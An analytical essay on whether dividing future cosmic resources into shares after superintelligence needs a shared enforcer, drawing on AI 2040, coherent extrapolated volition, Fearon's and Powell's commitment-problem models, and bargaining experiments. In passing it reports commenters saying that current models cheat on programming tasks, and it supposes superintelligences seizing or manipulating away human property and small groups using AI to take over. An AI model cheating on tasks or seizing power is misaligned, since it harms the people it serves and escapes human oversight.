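# Whether dividing resources after superintelligence requires a shared enforcer

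## Dividing the future into shares, and what it means to guarantee one

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and weapons design. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed have begun to ask who would direct it, what would happen to the resources it opened up, and whether rivals would go to war over it. One proposal is to agree in advance on a partition, which divides future resources into shares. Each party, such as a country, company or person, receives a guaranteed portion of future matter and energy, which it may use as it likes within any common rules. A monastery, a hedonist and a one-party state could all accept the same partition without agreeing on what the future is for. The shares are hard to guarantee because the partition has to last even if some parties later become strong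 enough to ignore it.

### Why control might be worth a fight

The loser of a race to superintelligence might lose everything, even if the machine does exactly what its makers ask, whereas coming second in a technology race usually means that a company loses some sales or a country some prestige. In *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors consider what happens if a company succeeds in aligning its AI. For some months a tiny group, perhaps one person, would control "the world's only army of superintelligences", and some of the options those systems proposed would amount to taking over the world.

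A government that expects to fall behind for good has reasons to race, steal, sabotage, or strike before its rival's lead becomes final, and it may have those reasons even if it has no wish to rule anyone. *How to make the future better*, an essay on long-term priorities, recommends supporting national sovereignty after human-level AI arrives because countries that expect to keep their independence would feel less need to race.

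Earth is a small part of what is at stake. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) sets out the physical limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach. Because space is expanding, about 95 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can see are already out of range. The reachable part contains roughly 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter, with at least 10²¹ stars. An equal split among the 8 billion people now alive would give each of them two and a half galaxies, or more than 100 billion stars. Everything people own today is worth about $500 trillion, so if the reachable universe sold for the same sum, a galaxy would cost $25,000.

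With quantities this large, compromise seems to require little sacrifice. One percent of the total is 200 million galaxies, more than anyone could use for any purpose familiar today. But someone who held that many might still want the rest.

### A goal for everyone, or a share for everyone

The older way to remove the motive for a fight is through the choice of the AI's goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this wish his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to all of humanity. The superintelligence would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, had thought longer, had the character they wish they had, and had spent a long upbringing together.

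In Yudkowsky's sketch, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. A strong and clear wish of 10 percent of people might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60 percent, and ruling an outcome out takes less agreement than steering towards one. Later in the essay he partly withdraws these rules, worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace a poor first design. Where wishes don't converge, the AI holds back. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips, but people don't agree like this about pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and leave the choice of toppings alone.

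CEV matters for conflict because whoever builds the AI does not get to impose their own values. Yudkowsky holds that the programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and one of his aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting goal. If every contender would run the same procedure on the same 8 billion people, a contender gains nothing extra by winning the race. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would object to a figure halfway between, but they might agree on an AI that works out the answer from evidence. Similarly, Alice cannot expect Carol and Dennis to back an AI that follows her extrapolated wishes over Bob's unless they think hers will match their own, and at that point extrapolating everybody's wishes is the obvious option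 for them to agree on.

Even a goal that includes everyone, such as CEV, needs a guarantee, because somebody will hold power before it is carried out. Arbital describes CEV as far too hard for a project's first attempt at advanced AI and leaves it for a second, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger. It suggests commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to make sure that the people who hold power in the meantime still carry out the agreement.

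CEV is the best-known example of a full merged target, meaning one goal that combines everyone's values and by which an AI would steer all resources. Shares leave everybody's values as they are and divide the resources instead. (The two can meet: Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step that could write its own replacement, and the replacement might turn out to be a partition.)

How well a share removes the motive to fight depends on what its holder thinks it could win by fighting. Suppose a country believes that racing gives it a 30 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing, and ignore any losses from the race itself. If it values each additional galaxy as much as the last, it will accept any guaranteed share above 30 percent. If it could do almost everything it cares about with one percent, it will gladly accept a guaranteed one percent, which leaves plenty for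 its rivals. The chance of keeping the share matters as much as its size. For a country that values every galaxy equally, a 40 percent share with a 70 percent chance of surviving is worth only as much as a guaranteed 28 percent, so it would do better to race.

### Galaxies as property

People discuss such divisions seriously, though with some embarrassment. *AI 2040* is mainly about the next decade and a half. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and its writers say they do not expect it to happen. *AI 2040* discusses who gets which galaxies in an epilogue and in a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the topic was placed there because the team feared policymakers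 in Washington would recoil from a discussion of which type of auction to use.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes the terms in order to argue against them. People would hold claims on space resources and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period, so wealth on Earth could buy galaxies. The planners also tentatively suggest releasing the resources slowly, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. In the epilogue, a tenth goes to people who behaved altruistically. The planners also worry that people who expect bargaining power to settle the division will spend the run-up to superintelligence competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

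The critic objects that tradable claims would set off that scramble, since whatever someone owned on the day superintelligence arrived would turn into permanent cosmic holdings. This is a case of lock-in, a decision that later generations cannot in practice reverse. One proposed remedy is to forbid the sale of shares. The essay's example is Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade saw control pass to a few owners. A second remedy is to hand out only the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later contest or civic process. One reader pointed out that a person could win the later rounds by making copies of himself.

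All of this assumes that a claim on a galaxy would mean something, which *On owning galaxies* flatly denies. It argues that property has always depended on somebody's capacity for violence, whether the owner's or a state's. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. On this view, a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over humanity, and could also persuade people to sign their property away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's holdings, much as countries follow international law when war would be worse for them, but that arrangement would not include humans. Even a benevolent AI would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

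Alexander agreed in the comments that nobody gets anything if the AI has goals of its own. But he thought there was a strong possibility that a successful AI would follow its specification, the document in which its company sets out how it should behave. Such documents require the AI to serve users, obey national law and defer to some corporate board, and he doubted there would be time to replace them with anything more ambitious. Property would then survive because the existing order would have developed into the new one without a break. Other commenters answered that current models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not internalised their specifications, and that a company could quietly rewrite the document in its own favour. Alexander thought a secret rewrite for one executive's benefit would be very hard because so many people would have to keep quiet.

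### Size, promise and power

One of the two disputes is about how large a share people get and on what terms they hold it, and the other is about what power guarantees that share. A historical comparison that entered the discussion in March 2026 shows how different these two questions can be.

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world along a line, with the west for Spain and the east for Portugal. Nobody had a map of what lay there, and Columbus insisted until his death that it was Asia. The treaty promised each crown the share on its side of the line, and the promise had force because either crown could retaliate if the other crossed it. This did not stop France, England and the Dutch, who had signed nothing and took land on both sides of the line over the next two centuries. The people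 who already lived in these lands were given no share and had no means of forcing anyone to give them one.

A plan for dividing the galaxies can offer large shares and word its promises carefully, yet do little to address power. *AI 2040*'s supplement does contain a suggestion, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops. Every probe sent to settle another star would carry a superintelligent guard to keep the settlers from seizing what belongs to others.

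The size of a share and the power of its holder also affect each other. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objected that "property is power", meaning that those who have more use it to take from those who have less. On Earth they can do this by paying for favourable laws. In space, matter and energy can also be made into weapons, so a partition that starts out very unequal, or that lets a few holders buy up the rest, could give one party enough power to overturn it.

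### The argument for an enforcer, step by step

An enforcer is an agent, human or AI, able to stop any party from breaking the terms of a partition. Here is the argument that shares need an enforcer, and that the parties must therefore agree on some values after all.

1. Shares are worth taking. Some holders would be better off, by their own lights, with other people's resources added to their own.
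2. Some of those holders could take them, now or later.
3. A promise alone does not stop a holder who would gain by breaking it and is able to do so.
4. So if shares are to hold, something besides the promise has to stop such holders.
5. Anything strong enough to stop every holder could also take the shares for itself or for a favourite, so it must itself be disposed to uphold them.
6. So the parties need some values in common, namely the ones that they want the enforcer to have.

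Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises. Step 6 also depends on an unstated assumption that the parties choose the enforcer together. If one side imposed the enforcer on the rest, the shares would depend on that side's goodwill, and everyone would still have a motive to fight over who gets to impose it.

The conclusion is awkward for supporters of partition, since shares were meant to avoid a negotiation over values. But it requires only a thin target, meaning the few values an enforcer needs to uphold a partition, such as no invasion and no forbidden weapons.

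Someone who thinks that wants run out will reject premise 1. Some wants do run out, such as the desire for more mansions after the first few. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* gives a reason to doubt that all wants do, because usable energy sustains life and thought, and a thousand galaxies would sustain roughly a thousand times as many years of both as one. The premise needs only a few holders whose wants don't run out. It would also be true of a holder with a nosy preference, meaning a preference about what happens inside someone else's share, who might invade a neighbour without wanting any of its stars.

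Premise 2 fails if technology settles into defence dominance, where territory requires far fewer resources to hold than to take. Forethought accept that each star or galaxy could then govern itself without much fear of conquest, but they think some dangers would still cross borders.

The third premise describes what scholars of war call a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. Humans have never found a general solution. Some people think AIs might solve it by binding each other directly, for instance by opening their workings to inspection. If so, the right kind of promise would be enough without a shared enforcer.

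Deterrence is a way around premise 5. In *AI 2040* itself, the great powers enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the threat of losing their computing hardware restrains them on the way to superintelligence. No single agent stands above the parties in such a regime, and they need little in common beyond a wish to keep what they have.

Both sides of the owning-galaxies dispute can accept premise 5, but they disagree about whether anything will satisfy it. Alexander thinks an AI trained to obey the law might uphold property as a matter of course, while *On owning galaxies* predicts a superintelligence that has all the power needed to uphold property but no disposition to do so.

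People who fear the enforcer more than they fear broken shares can accept every premise. They question the "if" in step 4, because guaranteeing shares may not justify having an agent that nobody can resist. Advocates of a full merged target can also accept the whole argument, and then ask why parties who have agreed on some values for such an agent should stop at a few.

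## The argument that shares fail without an enforcer

People who believe that shares need an enforcer rely most on the third premise, that a promise alone does not stop a holder who would gain by breaking it. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people living without any power over them all would be in a war of every man against every man. He thought nothing in that war could be unjust, because "where there is no common power, there is no law".

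In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, Hobbes grants that people see the value of justice and mercy, and that they keep such rules when they want to and can do so safely. But he argues that pride, revenge and partiality lead people to break them, and that only fear of punishment restrains these passions. He concludes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A share is a covenant of this kind. Each party promises to leave everyone else's matter and energy alone, and the promise has to hold for as long as there is anything left to take.

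The modern version of the argument does not require anyone to be proud, vengeful or badly informed. If the argument depended on the passions, a believer in shares could reply that wiser parties would keep their word, since a superintelligence need not be proud or vengeful and people who took its advice might be calmer than Hobbes's contemporaries.

### How two sides that prefer peace can end up at war

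War destroys things, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Suppose each side's losses from fighting would equal 5 percent of what they are fighting over. Strongland can then expect 75 percent from a war and Weakville 15 percent, so both would be better off with any split that gives Strongland between 75 and 85 percent.

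The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that such a split exists under broad conditions, and asked why rational states still fail to agree on it. Sometimes each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to bluff. Other times they can see a good deal but can't trust each other to keep it, which is the commitment problem. The essay on Strongland applies both explanations to the run-up to superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous of the two.

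Superintelligent spies and analysts might do a lot to reduce ignorance, but they would do less to solve commitment problems. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of combat each side knows the other's abilities well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why such long wars continue. Powell also points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

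It also doesn't help much that galaxies are easy to divide. Powell considers two states that want a piece of territory which only one of them can have. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw would still have its army. Parties to a contract dispute can use binding arbitration, but arbitration does little if the loser can refuse to comply.

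### A worked example

A simple example illustrates the commitment problem. Two sides divide a flow of resources worth 1 in every period, such as the energy output of a galaxy. One side is in decline. If it fights now, it wins the whole flow permanently with probability p. If it waits, that probability drops to p′ and stays there. War reduces each side's payoff by c per period. Each side discounts the next period by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.99, a gain one period from now counts for 99 percent of the same gain today. Averaged over all periods, war now is worth p − c to the declining side.

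To keep the peace, the rising side can offer the entire flow this period. It has nothing more to give at that point, and one period makes up only 1 − δ of the value of the whole future. From the next period on, the rising side is stronger and will offer only what its rival could then get by fighting, p′ − c. The declining side therefore fights now if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c)

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, with p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and δ = 0.99. For the declining side, war now is worth 0.45 and peace is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × (p′ − 0.05). Peace is worth less than war once p′ falls below about 0.494, so a loss of roughly 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to start a war. With δ = 0.5, the current period makes up half of the total value. This is more than the 0.45 from war, so the declining side never fights.

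This is Fearon's model, except that he counts the cost of war once instead of in every period. He states the test in terms of the rising side's chances of winning, p₁ now and p₂ later, and gets δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Both sides know all the odds and would like to avoid the cost of fighting. The declining side fights because it foresees the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, not because it expects an attack.

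The 0.6 figure depends on an assumption about who benefits from peace. In Fearon's model the rising side makes every offer, so it keeps everything that the two save by not fighting. Powell asks a more demanding question: what is the most that the rising side could credibly promise? It will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − p′ − c, so it can leave its rival at most p′ + c. In the notation used here, the declining side is then certain to fight only if

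p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c)

With the same numbers, p′ now has to fall below about 0.394, a loss of 10.6 points. The extra ten points are what the two sides together would lose by fighting. If the odds fall by between 0.6 and 10.6 points, the rising side could keep the peace only by being generous.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Fall in winning odds that leads to war if the rising side keeps the savings from peace | Fall that leads to war even if it gives them all away |
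|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never fights | never fights |
| 0.7 | 23.6 points | 33.6 points |
| 0.9 | 6.1 points | 16.1 points |
| 0.99 | 0.6 points | 10.6 points |
| 0.999 | 0.06 points | 10.1 points |

More destructive wars raise the threshold a lot under Powell's assumption but very little under Fearon's. With δ = 0.99, if each side lost 0.2 per period from war instead of 0.05, Powell's threshold would rise to about 41 points, while Fearon's would rise only from 0.6 to 0.7.

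A share can also fail without a war. Suppose the odds of winning fall from 50 percent to 20 for the impatient side, which has δ = 0.5. It doesn't fight, but from the next period on it receives between 0.15 and 0.25 of the flow, whatever the original agreement promised. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory one side concedes makes the other a little stronger. As long as strength grows smoothly with territory, the two never fight. The side making demands asks for a little more each time, stopping where its rival is indifferent between conceding and fighting. For someone promised a fixed share, this peace is hardly better than defeat. Without an enforcer, what a holder keeps depends on what it could win or defend, not on what the treaty promised.

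### Long futures and uneven growth

The table shows that the danger depends on the parties' patience as well as the size of the cosmic prize. A ruler who expects ten more years in office has limited use for a galaxy. A person who expects to live for a million years, or an AI built to pursue a goal indefinitely, might weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present. Any bribe that can be delivered in one period is then trivial compared with what a victory would secure. Patience makes cooperation harder in this case because the winner of one successful war no longer needs to deal with the loser. It usually makes cooperation easier, because people behave better when they expect to meet again.

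A long future also gives a promise more time to fail. If the chance that somebody overturns a partition is only one in 10,000 per century, the partition has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

Growth threatens bargaining when it is fast and uneven. If both sides double their strength together, their chances of winning may not change. If one side's chance falls by 20 percentage points in a single period, the drop far exceeds both thresholds for δ = 0.99. Spread over 50 periods, the same loss is 0.4 points per period, which is below both thresholds, so the rising side can keep offering its rival enough to prevent a fight. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting.

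A lead in superintelligence might produce such a shift. Within months, it could reduce a government's odds of winning from even to almost none, and its rival could not make a million years of concessions in advance. The same could happen later between two shares if one holder made a discovery that the other had missed. At technological maturity, when there is little left to discover, the odds might shift less. That would weaken this part of the argument for the far future, but it would still apply while people were drawing up the partition.

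The historical evidence for this mechanism is only moderate. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. He thinks fear of Russia was one of several causes of the First World War, and that it made German leaders more willing to gamble.

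### Seizing a neighbour's share

The most direct way to break a partition is to invade. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because a strategy such as tit-for-tat relies on the victim punishing a cheat in the next round, and here the victim would be dead.

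How bad this gets depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose one holder has a 60 percent chance of winning if it attacks and a 45 percent chance if its neighbour does, and war costs each of them 5 percent of what they own between them. The first holder will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least 55 percent of the total. The neighbour has a 55 percent chance of winning if it attacks, so it will refrain only if peace gives it at least 50 percent. These demands add up to 105 percent, so under any division at least one of them gains by attacking. In general, this happens when the advantage of going first, here 15 points, exceeds the combined cost of war, here 10.

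Fearon thought such a large first-strike advantage was rare among real states. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon thought the advantage of striking first mattered mainly because it narrows the room for a deal, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. If defence were stronger than attack, the room for a deal would widen, and critics of the enforcer focus on this case.

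### Arming inside a share

A holder can also threaten its neighbours without crossing a border, by turning its own matter and energy into weapons. In the worked example, the neighbour's odds fall from p to p′ though no border moves. A buildup can be threatening even without hostile intent. An enormous computer built for astronomy might design missiles just as well, and even a neighbour who trusted the astronomers completely would have to wonder who would own the computer in a thousand years.

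One solution is for the side gaining strength to give some of it away. Fearon finds a precedent in the European practice of "compensation", under which a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Holders of shares could do something similar, and might find it easier than states did, because copying a new design takes almost no resources. But they would have to share their designs fully. If one side could keep its best design secret while handing over the second best, its neighbours would be no safer.

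If the parties police only the borders between their shares, neighbours won't discover a buildup until it has changed the odds in a conflict. To prevent this, the parties need limits on what each holder may build, and someone has to check that holders comply.

The expense of arms can cause a war even when neither side is pulling ahead, because each side has to keep paying to guard its share. Powell cites a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might push the country into war or dictatorship. Eisenhower wrote that the United States would then have to consider starting the war at the best moment it could choose. Over a million years, even a modest annual defence bill could look worse than one costly attempt to remove the need for it.

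An enforcer could reduce the resources that everyone devotes to defence, provided that it used fewer resources than the armies it replaced. This gives even peaceful holders a reason to want one, since they may prefer to use their energy for something other than weapons.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Nearly all the resources in a cosmic partition would start out uninhabited. A treaty could assign every galaxy to someone, but a galaxy's owner might be billions of light-years away when somebody else's probe arrived. The line that Spain and Portugal drew to divide new lands between them did not keep their rivals out, even though the Atlantic took only weeks to cross.

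In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models how an unregulated race to settle space might unfold. Small craft called seeds travel to "oases" around stars and grow into colonies, which launch new seeds towards stars further out. No one can enforce property rights in empty systems, so a colony's strategy determines whether its descendants stay near the front. Some colonists stop to build something pleasant, while others spend their resources on launching the next generation. After enough rounds, only descendants of those who kept up the highest sustainable average speed remain at the leading edge. Hanson uses this selection effect to predict which stars colonists settle, how long they stay, how many seeds they launch and how fast the seeds travel.

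The effect can arise even if most people aren't greedy. A thousand civilisations might want to turn their galaxies into gardens while one wants only to spread. If nobody restrains that one, it reaches more places first. The others must then either fall behind or copy it, and any star they burn for speed can't be used for gardens. Forethought worry about this waste but say its size is unclear, because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes.

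The evolutionary argument also depends on the length of each jump. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations in which to favour the most reckless strategy. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, considers probes that travel much further before they stop, which leaves few generations between the first launch and the last. A few founders who chose their launch policy carefully might then determine how the whole expansion went. They would still have reason to hurry if they expected rivals to hurry too, so long jumps weaken the evolutionary argument more than they weaken the ordinary motive to race.

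In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they act separately, competition determines which strategy wins. Supporters of an enforcer take this to mean that it has to be in place before the first probes leave. Until then, everyone who could launch a probe is in the same solar system, which a signal can cross in hours. After launch, nobody can catch up with probes travelling at close to the speed of light to announce new rules.

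### Punishment that arrives too late

On Earth, a government can usually let people act first and punish them afterwards, but distance makes this much harder. Forethought imagine an aggressor who conquers an inhabited galaxy. People in nearby galaxies might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and even then it would be unclear whose job it was to respond. Punishing the aggressor would be dangerous and take a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather improve its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

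Contracts between owners of distant shares face the same delay. In another of Forethought's examples, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one running hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may find out two million years later, after keeping his side of the bargain all that time. Andy's other trading partners might find out even later.

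Delay alone is a weaker objection to punishment than it seems, because an aggressor patient enough to find preventive war attractive would also care about a distant punishment. Suppose news of a conquest takes two million years to reach the next galaxy, and a fleet sent in response takes another two million to arrive. An aggressor who planned to enjoy the conquered galaxy for a billion years would have it for only 0.4 percent of that time before the fleet arrived. If it were certain that an overwhelming fleet would come, it would probably not attack.

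It is hard to ensure that a punishing fleet will come and be overwhelming. The aggressor has four million years to turn a whole galaxy into fortifications, and it knows that the punishers will gain little by attacking them. The punishers may not want to carry out their threat, so they have a commitment problem too. Punishment also comes too late for the conquered owners of the share, whom the partition was supposed to protect.

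Forethought concludes from this that the rules have to be enforced on the spot, before a violation succeeds. The argument is persuasive for galaxies but weak inside the solar system, where the parties would spend the early years of any agreement and an aggressor could face retaliation within days or months. The speed of light matters little there, so if shares need an enforcer, it is because power can change suddenly and striking first gives an advantage.

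### Two tests in the laboratory

Economists and political scientists have tested whether people behave as these models predict, although they can't run experiments on galactic war itself. The most surprising prediction is that a longer future leads to more conflict, whereas in repeated cooperation games it usually leads to less.

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model on 72 students in two equal groups. The students played for money in anonymous pairs. One player proposed how to divide a prize with the other, the responder. If the responder accepted, they divided it that way and moved on. If not, both paid 0.2 of one round's prize, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for as long as the game lasted. The proposer had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70 percent from then on. After each round, the game continued with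 a probability of 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other. In theory, responders in the 0.7 group should reject every first offer, while in the 0.3 group the proposer should offer 73 percent of the prize and the responder should accept.

Over the whole experiment, the short-future group rejected 53 percent of first offers and the long-future group rejected 58 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone went through the set of pairings twice, and the second time the rates were 51 and 63 percent (p = 0.08, one-sided). The gap was much clearer for generous offers (at least 70 percent of the prize), of which the short-future group rejected 31 percent and the long-future group 53 percent.

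People moved in the direction the model predicts but stayed far from the exact values. In the short-future group, this was partly because proposers offered too little, averaging 56 percent of the prize the first time through and 63 percent the second. They were learning, and Tingley studied this further with students in a game theory course. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject first offers than those who played before it, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

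McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the other route to war, in which two equally strong sides fight to escape the cost of staying armed. Their 72 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two players competed for 100 points a round, and each first paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to "split", they received 50 points each, or 20 after paying for arms, in every round. If either chose to "flip", the conflict destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked a winner. The winner took all 100 points in every later round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing more.

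With no chance of a second round, splitting was worth 20 points to each player and flipping was worth 5 on average. With a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round, flipping was worth 55 and splitting 40. With a 75 percent chance, flipping was worth 155 and splitting 80. Players chose to flip 27 percent of the time when there was no chance of a second round, 63 percent when the chance of continuing was 50 percent, and 66 percent when it was 75 percent. Because one player could start a conflict alone, only 51, 13 and 8 percent of matches, respectively, stayed peaceful.

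These effects are larger than Tingley's, partly because of the rules. Players made a single choice per match, between two options whose average payoffs they could work out. They could not agree to disarm, and the winner eliminated its rival permanently. A follow-up study, *The Costs of Conflict*, objects that the damage from a conflict should depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. Its model predicts more cooperation under that assumption. This matters for superintelligence because weapons that could wreck a galaxy would leave less for the winner.

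Both experiments suggest that the logic of the commitment problem can affect people who have no quarrel and no reason to hate or fear each other. Superintelligent parties might follow that logic more closely than students do, since they would make fewer mistakes in calculating what a war was worth. They might also change the rules, for example by making their promises binding, which no player in either experiment could do. The experimenters chose the odds, the costs and the length of the future, so the results do not show how much a war between two galaxies would destroy or how quickly the odds of winning one would change.

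Neither experiment gave the players an enforcer, so neither tested whether one would have kept the peace. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that independent courts and other third parties may be necessary where trust is too hard to achieve. Such institutions are expensive and take time to build, but McBride and Skaperdas expect people who care more about the future to be more willing to pay for them. The patience that makes a war worth fighting could therefore also make it worthwhile to set up an enforcer before fighting starts.

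## The argument that shares can defend themselves

The holders of shares don't need an enforcer if they have nothing to gain by attacking one another. That could happen if defence has the advantage over attack. Where defence falls short, the threat of retaliation might still deter attacks.

In the earlier example of two neighbours, striking first gave such an advantage that no division of their resources could satisfy both. Suppose instead that an attacker has only a 10 percent chance of winning, while war still costs each neighbour 5 percent of their combined resources. Attacking is then worth 5 percent of the total to either neighbour, so both will keep the peace under any division that leaves each of them at least that much. Preventive war also looks less attractive, because the side that fears decline would have to be the attacker.

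### Why conquering a star might not pay

In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued that settlers in space would split into many species with clashing cultures and end up in the permanent war that Hobbes described. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković replied, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, that interstellar warfare is close to a contradiction in terms. An invading fleet would spend years or centuries in transit and would have only what it carried. The defenders would have the resources of a whole planetary system, would know it far better, and could gather their forces wherever the fleet arrived. Ćirković puts their advantage at several orders of magnitude.

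He also doubts that an attacker would gain much. Losing defenders could wreck everything in the star system except the star. An attacker who wanted a star could take another one without a fight. Even if settlers had occupied 99 percent of the Milky Way, a billion or more stars would still be undefended. Some movements might want to conquer to spread an idea, but broadcasting it would take far fewer resources, and he points out that religions today rely more on televangelists than on crusaders.

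The undefended stars are less reassuring under a partition, because every one of them would belong to somebody. Taking an empty star from a distant owner would break the terms just as invading an inhabited system would. The threat to wreck everything would also do little to deter an invader who came for matter and energy. The Sun contains more than 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass, so the invader would lose very little if the defenders destroyed the rest.

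Ćirković makes an exception for a huge imbalance in technology, which he considers highly unlikely between two branches of humanity. But a lead in superintelligence might create one, at least for a while. The exception may matter less later on. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay discussed below, argued that all technologically mature civilisations would know roughly the same physics and could build roughly the same machines.

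Ćirković's argument about motives is weaker. He expects minds that copy themselves and no longer evolve by natural selection to lose their aggression and territorial instincts. But Fearon's declining power needs no such instincts, since it starts a war after calculating what it would lose by keeping the peace. Ćirković also says in the same paper that an AI bent on making spaceships would easily defeat one bent on making paperclips if they started out equal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conquest is rarely worthwhile.

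### Aim, armour and distance

Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, took the opposite view of war in space in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, and Stone expected destruction to stay ahead of defence as technology improved. For example, a self-replicating probe might study a star system's defences and redesign itself to beat them. One commenter added that any fast spacecraft is a weapon. A kilogram moving at 90 percent of the speed of light has about as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT.

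A reader called Lukas replied that destroying something far away requires an attacker to concentrate energy on a tiny target, and that the target can dodge. Suppose a habitat is ten light-years away. The attacker sees it where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam needs another ten years to get there. If the habitat drifts at one metre per second over those twenty years in a direction the attacker couldn't predict, the beam will miss by about 630,000 kilometres, roughly 50 times the width of the Earth. Planets and stars are much harder to move. Lukas called this just one argument and put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 percent.

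Stone has since moved towards the same view. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), a sequel to the first essay, Stone expects basic physics to favour the defender and suggests surrounding star systems with debris, which would destroy a probe that hit it at close to the speed of light.

None of this helps much at the beginning, when the parties to a partition would all be on Earth or close to it. Ćirković admits that an aggressor could reach its opponents far more easily on Earth than across a galaxy.

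People disagree about when the danger begins. In the discussion below *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone recalls the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because it would drift away from Earth's culture and control. Ćirković calls it naive to think that a colony on Mars would be more likely than staying on Earth to lead to new species and deadly conflict. He may be right, but his best argument for peace is distance, and Mars is too close to Earth for distance to prevent much conflict.

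### How large an advantage defenders need

Stone notes that defence dominance is a ratio, and that its size matters. If fortifications let a defender hold off ten times its own strength, and everyone owned two and a half galaxies, each holder would be safe from any single rival. But eleven people who pooled their shares could overrun a twelfth, and then a thirteenth. If holders could sell their claims, one of them might buy enough to exceed the ratio without forming an alliance. Attackers would lose some strength in transit, so the relevant ratio is between the defender's strength and the strength an attacker can deliver to the border.

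Potential victims could form alliances too. Stone considers a version in which all parties accept a cap on how much anyone may own, and several join forces to contain any party that exceeds it. Each has a selfish reason to help, since the offender might target it next. Stone still expects the arrangement to fail in a galaxy with billions of civilisations, because a few would eventually decide that the cap was foolish and combine their resources.

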